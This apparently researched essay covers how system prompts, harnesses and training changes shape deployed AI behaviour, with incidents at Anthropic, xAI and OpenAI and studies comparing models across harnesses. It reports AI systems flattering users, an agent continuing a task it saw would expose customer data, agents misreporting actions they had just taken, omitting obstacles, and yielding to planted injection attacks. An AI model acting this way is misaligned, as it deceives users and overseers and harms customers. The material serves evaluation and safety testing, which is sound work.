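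Idle sessions are normal for some heavy users, although Anthropic described them as a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post about the postmortem, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer, after recently closing dozens more. He estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens. To curb this, Anthropic added the length limit, a line in the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop.

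Anthropic had released that line on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a user who compared Claude Code before and after April 16 could easily have blamed the new model. But the drop also appeared with Opus 4.6, which suggests that the line caused it. A drop this small is hard to detect. On a test that a model passes 70% of the time, it takes about 1,900 independent runs of each version before a difference of three percentage points is twice its standard error.

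### Why it looked like one vague decline

The lower effort setting and the caching bug overlapped for almost two weeks but didn't affect the same people. Programmers who had chosen high effort by hand avoided the lower setting, and the bug affected only sessions that had been left idle. Between April 10 and April 16 none of the three changes was in effect, and then coding quality fell again. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". It had begun investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems.

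A user who wrote "Claude has got worse" therefore gave Anthropic very little information about the cause. A report with the date, the version of Claude Code, the effort setting and the age of the session would have let Anthropic separate the causes much sooner. Anthropic later credited users who sent feedback through the product or posted specific examples that others could reproduce.

Several of Anthropic's changes address particular gaps in its checks. More staff will use exactly the same version as the public. Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, with ablations to measure the effect of each line. Changes meant for one model will apply only to that model. Any change that might reduce quality in exchange for higher speed or lower cost will run for a trial period and reach users gradually.

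Anthropic also ran its automated code reviewer on the change that introduced the caching bug. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had all the relevant code, but missed it with Opus 4.6. The bug involved Claude Code's handling of conversations, the API and the reasoning feature, so Anthropic is extending the reviewer to read code from more than one repository.

All this is the company's own account, and outsiders could check only some of it. InfoQ describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. That fits Anthropic's explanation, although the session files alone aren't enough to tell which change was responsible.

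InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the limit. The user wrote a script to counter these instructions and got better results, which InfoQ took as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. The support is weak because the script countered five different habits at once.

### Grok's changed instructions

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers users on the social network X. In July 2025 it began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the bot had added deprecated instructions to its input. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off.

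Like Anthropic, xAI used ablations to find the instructions responsible, and it named three. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are "politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. With these instructions, Grok was likely to reply hatefully to a hateful thread.

The fault was harder to trace from outside the company. xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts since May, but Willison noticed that the line about political correctness did not appear anywhere in their published history. Anyone who had tried to reproduce the fault from the published prompt would have been testing the wrong input. PolitiFact notes that xAI had also changed the public prompt a few days earlier, telling Grok to "not shy away from" politically incorrect claims. xAI's ablations are good evidence that the three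 old lines were at fault, but they don't rule out that the newer instruction made things worse. To settle that, someone would have to run the same posts with both sets of instructions, with each alone, and with neither.

The prompts had become public because of an earlier incident. On May 14, 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. According to IT-Online, xAI said someone had bypassed the review process for prompt changes and altered the prompt to require a specific response on a political topic. xAI restored the previous prompt, as The Decoder (2025) reported, and promised stricter checks and a team to monitor answers around the clock. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that xAI did not explain how the person had been able to make the change.

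In February, Grok had also briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had pushed an unapproved change to the prompt. A few lines of text were the technical cause in both cases, but the lasting problem was that one person could change them without approval.

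Outsiders can test published prompts. The Decoder reports that The New York Times ran 41 political questions through Grok's API with the system prompts xAI had used at different times. This isolates the effect of the prompts, as long as the model stays the same throughout the test. It recreates what users saw at the time only if xAI hasn't changed the model since and the published prompts were complete. The July incident gives reason to doubt that they were complete.

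### A model trained to please

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This fault came from training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

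Each of those changes looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The combined model also did well on evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not test for sycophancy, and it released the model. OpenAI later said that the release was the wrong decision and that it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch.

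OpenAI was more tentative in its diagnosis than Anthropic and xAI, saying the changes "may have played a part". An engineer can delete a line from a prompt and rerun a test within minutes, but OpenAI would have to repeat part of the training to remove one reward signal. Comparing versions shows that an update caused a fault, but not always which part of the update did. The product layer may also have contributed, since OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

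OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public account, promised longer-term changes to both training and system prompts.

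### Repairing one layer from another

OpenAI's Sunday night change addressed a fault in the model by changing the product layer. xAI did the same in July 2025 with Grok 4, a newer model that often searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as abortion or the war in Gaza. Its system prompt contained no instruction to do this. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that, when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then looked up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI also said it was working on a fix to the underlying model.

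A more recent case concerns Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the system card, OpenAI's report on its safety testing, lists this among its main findings. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions, though the models themselves still have the tendency.

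People who use the same models outside Codex don't get those instructions. OpenAI also sells both models through its API, and Willison (2026) reports in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that he had added them to his own command-line tool by launch day. If the invented bank switched to GPT-6.2 Sol, its assistant might try to issue a refund, get an error, and tell the customer only that it had looked into the matter, and nothing in Codex would prevent this.

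The objection is therefore right that a fix made through instructions protects only the products that carry it, but some safeguards outside the model aren't limited in this way. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use that involves tools, whichever product the request comes from. This monitoring is meant to catch bad behaviour, though, and wouldn't add the missing sentence to the bank's reply.

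A fix in the model would reach more products, but only as each builder moved to the new version. It would also take longer, and users need some protection in the meantime. The bank could write its own instruction to report every obstacle, but would have to test that instruction. Anthropic's length limit was also an instruction meant to correct a habit of the model, and it made the coding worse.

For refunds, the bank has a more reliable option because its harness receives the error from the refund tool. Ordinary code can then display "No refund has been made" regardless of the model's reply. This works only for failures the harness can detect. If the model skipped the second page of a customer's letter and didn't mention it, there would be no error, and the bank would still depend on the instruction and the model.

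Whichever repair the bank chooses, it should record which version of the model the repair was for, and repeat the test without the repair when a new version arrives. Otherwise old corrections pile up in the prompt after people have forgotten what they were for.

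## Testing the finished product and not only the model

Most published test scores come from researchers calling a model through an API, with little or no software around it. The invented bank's customers only use the model inside a product, so before the bank relies on such a score, it needs to know how well the score holds there. Several research groups measured this in 2026.

### The same questions through the API and in the app

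In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through both the chatbot's web page and the matching API. They asked each question five times through each. The questions came from nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), six on general knowledge and reasoning and three on social bias, sycophancy and factual reliability.

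The researchers tried to make the software around the model the only difference between the two sides. They opened a new chat for every question and switched off memory and personalisation. Where the product allowed it, they also switched off tools such as web search. They sent each question to both sides within seconds of each other, so that an update in between could not explain a difference in the answers.

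Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat interface. All seven systems had a lower average score in the chat interface, by between 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking and 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. Through the API, GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 differed by 4.5 points on average, so moving from the API to the chat interface could lower accuracy about as much as going back a version. Test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong, was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the chat interface.

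Some individual gaps were much larger. In the sycophancy test, each model read a post about a personal dispute and a rewritten version with the moral positions reversed, and it lost marks if it sided with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower on this test in the chat interface than through the API. In other cases, scores were higher in the interface. On the bias test, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 91.5% through the API and 93.9% in the app, while GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 92.8% through the API and 90.8% in the app. A buyer who used the API scores to choose the less biased model would have picked the one that did worse in the app.

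Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the interface's behaviour through the API. Adding system prompts that had circulated publicly brought consistency close to the interface's, but the average accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. These figures are larger than 3.4 partly because they ignore direction, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. Changing the sampling and reasoning settings didn't reliably close the gap either. The companies generally don't disclose which exact version of a model the app uses, so part of the gap may come from the model itself. A buyer who relied on the API score would be misled whatever the cause, though an engineer would need to know the cause to repair the fault.

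A model's behaviour in an app and through an API can differ even more in long conversations. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They ran 14 opening messages with GPT-4o and GPT-5, in the app and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns in each. Two research assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for protective ones, such as suggesting outside help.

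GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, counting both frequency and strength. In the app it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less between the two, and behaved somewhat worse in the app. Testing only through the API would therefore have overstated how much the newer model improved on GPT-4o for ChatGPT users. OpenAI had presented both API models in its documentation as a way to evaluate the chat product's behaviour.

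Each combination had only 14 conversations, and the two assistants' grades for individual behaviours correlated only moderately, at 0.41. The main results held with either assistant's grades and with GPT-5's.

The team also compared its API results from October 2025 with an earlier benchmark's results from that August. In August, GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. By October the proportions had reversed, although the model's name in the API was the same. GPT-4o's results hardly changed, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the reversal.

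The bank can't correct for this by taking a few points off an API score, because the size and direction of the gap vary by model and task.

### One model in several harnesses

An outsider who compares an app with an API can't see everything that differs between them. Other researchers have run the same model in several harnesses, which gives better evidence that the software caused the difference in results.

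*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the invented bank's situation. It uses a simulated retail bank with a forty-section manual, whose rules paraphrase EU law on consumer credit, payments and other services. Four models, all small enough for a bank to run on its own computers, each handled 156 cases in five harnesses. In one harness, ordinary code looked everything up in advance and the model made a structured decision. In another, the model called tools step by step with the whole manual in its prompt. The other three each changed one thing about this second harness: in one the model had to search for the manual's rules, in another it also received a long customer history, and in the last a second copy of the model reviewed each action before it happened.

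The harness made a large difference to one model and no detectable difference to another. Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly with the reviewer but 82.1% when it had to search for the rules, dropping from first of the four models to last. For DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, the best and worst harnesses were only 1.9 points apart. Huyut tested whether harness effects differ between models and got a p-value of 0.07, which means that results at least this uneven would turn up about 7% of the time even if the effects were the same. The pattern is therefore suggestive but not established.

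The models had trouble with dates in all five harnesses. In cases about the 14-day right to withdraw from a loan, their accuracy ranged from 67% to 71% across the harnesses, because none of the harnesses counted the days for them.

A harness can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) put 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first without a harness and then inside five harnesses built for scientific research. They tried each request three times and counted a failure if any answer was harmful. Without a harness, GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the requests. Inside the five harnesses, it failed on 2%, 4%, 20%, 24% and 72%.

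The newest model Lee and colleagues tested, GPT-6-Luna, failed on at most 4% of the plain requests in any harness. But an attacker who kept adjusting a request in response to earlier answers succeeded on 2% of the requests when the model was alone and on 8% to 30% when it was in a harness. One harness, however, reduced the success rate of such attacks on GPT-5.2 from 56% to 36%. Lee and colleagues could not identify which parts of the harnesses were responsible. When they disabled tools or memory in two of the harnesses, success rates changed by at most six percentage points.

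Researchers who compare safety in this way have to rule out incompetence, since an agent that can't install any software will never install a malicious program. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each of its 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless task that needs the same skills. It scores an agent's safety only on tasks whose harmless version the agent completed in all four attempts. Automatic checks on files, databases and server logs determine whether harm occurred. The team ran 86,496 trials on 51 combinations of 11 models and 5 harnesses.

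GLM-5.3 completed 96.2% of the harmless versions of the risky tasks in both Mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness, and Codex, so a test of competence alone would have shown no difference between the two harnesses. On the risky tasks themselves, the model did harm at least once in four attempts on 28.4% of tasks in Mini-SWE-agent and 77.0% in Codex.

Feng and colleagues suspect that the system prompt in Codex, which tells the model to "keep going until the query is completely resolved", makes agents less likely to stop. In one run, the model Kimi-K3 wrote in its reasoning that a requested change would expose customers' data and raised the option of pausing. It then cited the harness's instruction to work autonomously and went ahead. In another run with the same instructions, it stopped. The researchers had switched off approvals and Codex's built-in sandbox, so the 77.0% figure does not apply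 to Codex with its stricter protections on.

The effect of changing the harness differs by model. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which agents were falsely told that their correct, finished work had caused a later fault, and had no access to evidence that could settle the matter. Grok-4.5 damaged the work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and in 37.2% to 43.1% of runs in three other harnesses. MiniMax-M3 damaged it in 41.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 30.0% to 35.0% in the others. GPT-5.6-Sol's rate stayed between 47.9% and 49.9% in all four.

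Some differences between harnesses are too small to distinguish from chance. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 570 tasks in which an agent had to establish the facts before acting, such as refunding a duplicate charge. They tested each model in the harness associated with its family, such as Claude Code for Claude, and in one that all five shared. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 4.4 points higher in its own harness than in the shared one, and GLM-5.2 scored 6.8 points lower. For the other three models, the data were compatible with no difference.

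A small difference in average score can hide many differences on individual tasks. Qwen3.8-Flash scored 2.8 points higher in its own harness than in the shared one, but the two harnesses gave opposite results on 134 tasks, or 23.5%. It succeeded on 75 of these only in its own harness and on 59 only in the shared one. Some of these results would probably also have differed between two sets of runs in the same harness, so the harness doesn't account for all 134.

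Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for letting it act. Lin and colleagues tested three of their combinations on the same cases in two forms. The agents judged a proposed action correctly at least 95% of the time, but handled at most 52% of the cases when they had to investigate and act themselves.

### Why the choice of model still comes first

*ACTBENCH* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model affected the attack success rate more than changing the harness did. It tested agents on 300 ordinary tasks in which an attacker had planted malicious material where the agent would come across it. Across 15 models in the OpenClaw harness, the success rate ranged from 10.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 94.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Across six harnesses running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it ranged from 73.7% to 94.4%.

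The comparison probably understates what a harness can do. It included fewer harnesses than models, and a range tends to widen as more items are added. Yao and colleagues also compared the harnesses using only their most vulnerable model, which may be the hardest to protect. Consistent with this, Feng and colleagues found that the harness made less difference to the safety of weak models than of strong ones.

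The other experiments allow a similar comparison. The table shows the difference in percentage points between the highest and lowest results, calculated from the published figures. A range such as "2 to 70" means that the difference varied by model or harness.

| Experiment | What it counted | Between models in one harness | Between harnesses with one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Successful attacks | 84.3 | 20.7 |
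| Feng and colleagues | Risky tasks that ended in harm | 65.7 to 77.9 | 6.3 to 14.6 for ten models, 48.6 for GLM-5.3 |
| Lin and colleagues | Tasks handled correctly | 23.9 | 2.8 to 6.8 |
| Mao and colleagues | Runs that damaged correct work | 47.6 in Claude Code (14 models), 14.8 to 17.9 in the other harnesses (three models) | 1.9 to 15.8 |
| Lee and colleagues | Plain harmful requests answered | 6 to 68 | 2 to 70 |
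| Huyut | Cases handled correctly | 3.9 to 7.7 | 1.9 to 11.5 |

The choice of model usually matters more than the harness when the candidate models differ widely in quality, but the harness can matter just as much when they are close, as in the banking experiment. Huyut also cites two studies in which the harness had little effect on average. In one, by David Gringras, it explained only 0.5% of the variation in the safety scores of six models, although it strongly affected some of them. In the other, coding agents broke safety rules at nearly the same rate in three harnesses.

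It therefore makes sense for the bank to choose a model first, at least provisionally. Tests in a simple harness are good enough to eliminate the worst candidates. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, did harm on at least 89.4% of the risky coding tasks in every harness that Feng and colleagues tried.

Such tests are much less reliable for choosing among shortlisted models. In Mini-SWE-agent, GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 looked equally safe, with harm on 28.4% and 28.7% of tasks. In Claude Code, the figures were 42.7% and 20.9%. A product builder who treated the first result as a tie and chose GLM-5.3 for use in Claude Code would have had about twice the rate of harm as with Claude Opus 4.8. The bank should therefore test the whole product with two or three models.

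### A test plan for the invented bank

Suppose the bank has three models left and is considering two harnesses, the old workflow and the new agent. It should test all six combinations on the same cases. Testing the three models in one harness and only the best of them in the other would save money, but it would miss a model that behaves quite differently in the second harness, as GLM-5.3 did in Codex.

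The cases should come in matched pairs. In one, the customer uploads the furniture shop's letter with the words "Refund approved", but the bank's disputes system contains no approval. In the other, the letter is the same but the system does contain the approval, so the assistant should pay. An assistant that refused every refund would handle every case of the first kind correctly and every case of the second kind wrongly. The bank has to count wrongful payments and wrongful refusals separately, because a change that makes the assistant more cautious could reduce one and increase the other while the total stays the same.

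The cases also have to be hard enough. In a first trial with a shorter manual, Huyut got scores between 97.3% and 100% in every harness, which left almost no room for a difference between them. For the main experiment, Huyut used a longer manual, gave calendar dates instead of numbers of days, and had customers argue back.

The bank should take its test results from the ledger and the log of tool calls, since the conversation can be misleading. In 26% of the violations in Huyut's experiment, the assistant told the customer that it had not done something it had just done. Typically, it processed a withdrawal from a loan after the deadline and then said it couldn't because the deadline had passed. Someone who read only the transcript would have recorded a correct refusal. The 26% is approximate because it depends on the judgement of two models, which the researcher checked against a sample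 of 100 cases.

Each test case needs several runs. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, attacks on Qwen3.7-max succeeded in 37.7% of cases on the first attempt and in 54.7% within three attempts. The bank should decide before testing how to count results that vary between runs. It can average scores for accuracy or tone over all runs, but if the assistant shows one customer's records to another in any run, that case should count as a failure.

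The bank then needs to test the best-performing combination through its own app, with the real router, classifiers and permissions, on test accounts that hold no real money. This is the only stage at which the bank tests everything its customers will use. A smaller set of cases is enough to reveal a large gap between the app's results and the earlier ones.

Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, the system instructions, the tools or the code that coordinates them changes. The bank can keep this manageable by running a few hundred of its most serious test cases after every prompt change, and the full set when it changes the model or adds a tool that can move money. Even a small prompt change can do damage, as Anthropic found with the length limit in Claude Code.

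The bank should also run the smaller set every week or so, even when it has changed nothing, because GPT-5's behaviour reversed while its name stayed the same. If the cloud platform offers a version of the model that doesn't change, the bank should use that one.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose the bank's assistant handles 85% of the test cases correctly, and the bank wants to know whether a change has lowered this by 3.4 points, to 81.6%. That is the average gap that Wang and colleagues found between the API and the app. The bank accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size (the power). If the old and new versions answer separate sets of questions, each needs this many:

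n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.816 × 0.184) ÷ 0.034² ≈ 1,900

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. The second bracket measures the random variation in the two scores, and 0.034 is the fall the bank wants to detect. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, small falls need many more questions to detect. Detecting a fall from 85% to 75% takes about 250 questions per version, while a fall to 84% takes about 21,000.

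The bank can usually use fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones. The comparison then depends only on the questions where one version is right and the other wrong. Suppose only the old version is right on 6.7% of the questions and only the new version on 3.3%, which again makes a difference of 3.4 points. The bank would then need about 680 questions for McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs. The number rises as the versions disagree more often. If they disagreed on 23.5% of the questions, as the two Qwen harnesses did, the bank would need about 1,600.

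Repeated runs can't replace a larger set of questions. Suppose the product scores 85%, and two runs of the same question agree 94.8% of the time, the average for the chat interfaces in Wang and colleagues' study. Running every question five times would then improve the estimate of the product's score only about as much as adding 20% more questions, because most repeats give the same result. Repeated runs are mainly useful for revealing occasional failures.

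With six combinations, the bank could make 15 pairwise comparisons. If it tests them all at the 5% level, it is quite likely to get at least one false positive. It should choose in advance the few comparisons that matter, or apply a stricter threshold to each.

A difference that is not statistically significant doesn't prove that a change is harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.7 points higher in Codex than in the shared harness that Lin and colleagues used, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.0 to 9.5. The harness may have made no difference or a large one. The bank could set the largest fall in score it would accept, say two points, and approve a change only if the interval excludes any larger fall.

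For rare but serious errors, even 1,900 questions may be too few. If the assistant never shows a customer someone else's records in 1,900 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 630. At 5,000 conversations a day, that would be about eight leaks daily. Ordinary code that checks who may open which account protects against this much better than more testing would.

### Why outside auditors mostly test the API

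An auditor can cheaply send thousands of questions to an API and choose many of the settings, whereas a chat interface is designed for a person typing. To test the ChatGPT app, Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants copy and paste the messages in 28 conversations of 20 turns each.

Wang and colleagues wrote a program that operates the chatbots' web pages, but they limited it to 150 questions every three hours and paused it for two hours whenever a site stopped accepting more. Their six general benchmarks originally contained 28,659 questions. Asking each one once at that rate would take about 24 days, so they used a selection of 858, which takes about 17 hours. A company's terms of service may also restrict auditors' automated use of its web pages, even for research.

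Interfaces also hide more from the auditor. A company may send different accounts to different versions of a model, or test a new feature on only some users. In Gemini, the researchers could not switch off web search and had to ask the model not to use it. ChatGPT's router moves some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no way to test this automatically at scale. If an auditor's results change from one month to the next, the cause could be a new model, a new system prompt or something else, and the auditor cannot change one layer at a time to find out.

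Kirgis and colleagues want companies to offer automated access that reproduces the chat interface as closely as possible. The invented bank could do this for its assistant by giving auditors an API that passes each message through the same system prompt, router, classifiers and tools as the app, connects to test accounts, and returns a log of what each component did. Auditors should still try some cases in the app itself to check that the results match.

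## What the developer's safety evidence covers once others build on the model

By the time the hypothetical bank starts testing its assistant, the developer has tested the model for dangerous abilities and undesirable behavior, and has usually published some of the results. Relying on these results would save the bank a great deal of work. Whether it can do so depends partly on whether safety is a property of the model or of the system around it, which is still disputed.

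### Does safety belong to the model or the system?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by examining the model alone. Their main example is a phishing email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The text is ordinary, and the harm lies in the linked web page, which the model never receives. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use a model's output, such as in the scanners that check incoming mail.

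They limited the argument mostly to misuse, and thought it applied less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection. They also allowed exceptions for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They initially included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that exception after a reader objected that a model can't determine who consented. Many developers have their models refuse all nudes, which they can do with little loss, but a model that refused all emails would be useless.

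Narayanan and Kapoor also distrusted developers' own tests for misuse. A developer that finds its model giving out dangerous information can train the model to stop. But if the developer builds a powerful hacking system around the model and the system works, the developer may have no fix, and would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. Developers therefore have little reason to look hard for such misuse, so Narayanan and Kapoor wanted outsiders to lead this kind of testing.

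Developers write frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise safeguards for models that cross them. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) argues that these frameworks provide security but not safety. An international standard defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, judged by society's current values. Security means enforcing a policy written by its owner. Under these frameworks, the developer chooses the thresholds, checks whether its model stays within them, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because its most visible component has been trained to behave well. That training works only on what reaches the model's input, and it can't establish what the user intends or what other software will do with the output.

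Singhal accepts that safeguards in the model are necessary and takes no position on how well they work. Singhal's argument concerns what a developer may claim after its model passes. This matters to the bank because the losses it can tolerate may differ greatly from those the developer considers tolerable.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. One reason to work on the model is that its abilities and tendencies carry over into every product built on it. Singhal describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on a narrow set of insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humans. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head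 Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that GPT-6.2 Astra tends to produce what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

Singhal's essay also contains a good argument for the other side, that flaws should be fixed in the model. In most institutions, an important judgement passes through several people, who can catch one another's mistakes. Copies of a model share the same defects, so unless something downstream stops it, a flaw from training reaches every deployment at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

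The phishing example works because writing an email takes no rare ability. Few can find an unknown security flaw in a widely used program, so testing whether a model can do it informs everyone who builds on that model. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor rated the extra risk from open models in this area as low, but models have since become much better at finding such flaws. A harder problem is that the test result also depends on the software and resources the testers gave the model.

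### What others can add after the tests

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) write in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that most current safety policy assumes a model's capabilities depend mainly on the data and computation used to train it, and that a developer can therefore measure them before release. They call improvements that come from anything other than a better base model "non-model gains". Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and two at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

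Suppose a developer tests a model m in a set T of setups, each with its own harness, tools and budget, and reports the best result:

reported capability = max c(m, s), over all setups s in T

The model's real limit is its best performance across every setup that anyone could build. That limit can't be lower than the reported figure, and it may be much higher. A developer that writes "this model cannot do X" is generalizing from the setups in T to all possible setups. Someone can disprove the claim without changing the model, by finding a setup in which it does X.

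Inference gain comes from using more computation while the model answers, through longer reasoning or many attempts. One technique let a small Qwen model match much larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A malicious user who gets past a model's safeguards may achieve more than the testers did by using more computation. The user may instead avoid the safeguards altogether by running a weaker, downloadable model for longer.

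Systems gain comes from tools, elaborate prompts, teams of agents and other additions made after standard training. Google's Big Sleep combined a model with a code browser and a debugger, and in 2024 it became the first agent built on a language model to find a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex harness around Claude Code for its attacks. A harness costs far less to build than a model, and anyone can copy it once its design is public. Better models also make elaborate harnesses more effective, so the number of setups worth testing grows with each release.

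Asset gain comes from something the testers don't have, such as a list of undisclosed software flaws, data on dangerous pathogens or a government's cyber test range. Earlier research that Goemans and colleagues cite found that specialised data could improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would. The developer can't measure this gain without the asset. But few organisations hold such assets, so this affects fewer cases than the other gains do.

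Robots and continual learning could make tests before release even weaker evidence of safety. A mistake that is harmless on a screen may injure someone when the model controls a machine. A model that keeps learning from its users might pass every test and then gradually lose the effects of its safety training.

### How much the setup adds on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, now reports scores from two harnesses, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness adds features that the developer designed for its own models. For OpenAI's models,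 these features are retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

According to ARC Prize's results, which Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% in the adapted one. ARC Prize also published scores for the earlier GPT-6 Astra at each level of reasoning effort. That model scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with effort set to "none" and 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort, and the adapted run cost less. A tester who used only the Standard harness could have greatly underestimated the model even at maximum reasoning effort.

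OpenAI had come across the same effect in July. It was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and found that turning on the same two features tripled them (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

Outsiders can find such gains too. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source kit for building agents, reports that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, though the two figures may come from different games because ARC Prize keeps some of its games private. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 in ARC Prize's public competition on a single graphics processor in nine hours. It used a compressed version of an openly available Qwen model, and its agents saved confirmed rules and reusable scripts in files. Frieder credits many small choices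 in design and training, including some further training of the model, so not all of the gain came from outside the model. But no developer or cloud platform could have prevented anyone from building the system.

Coverage of the same test also shows how easily people credit the wrong component. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says TNW's own launch coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the older model's score came from the Standard harness. The new model still deserves much of the credit, because even if OpenAI's two settings had also tripled the older model's score on ARC Prize's private games, it would have reached only about 23%.

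A gain of 30 points on these puzzles doesn't imply a similar gain in hacking or biology, because remembering earlier discoveries is especially useful in a long game with hidden rules. Still, the results show that a well-known test, run by careful people, can miss a large part of what a model can do.

### Who should look for the gains

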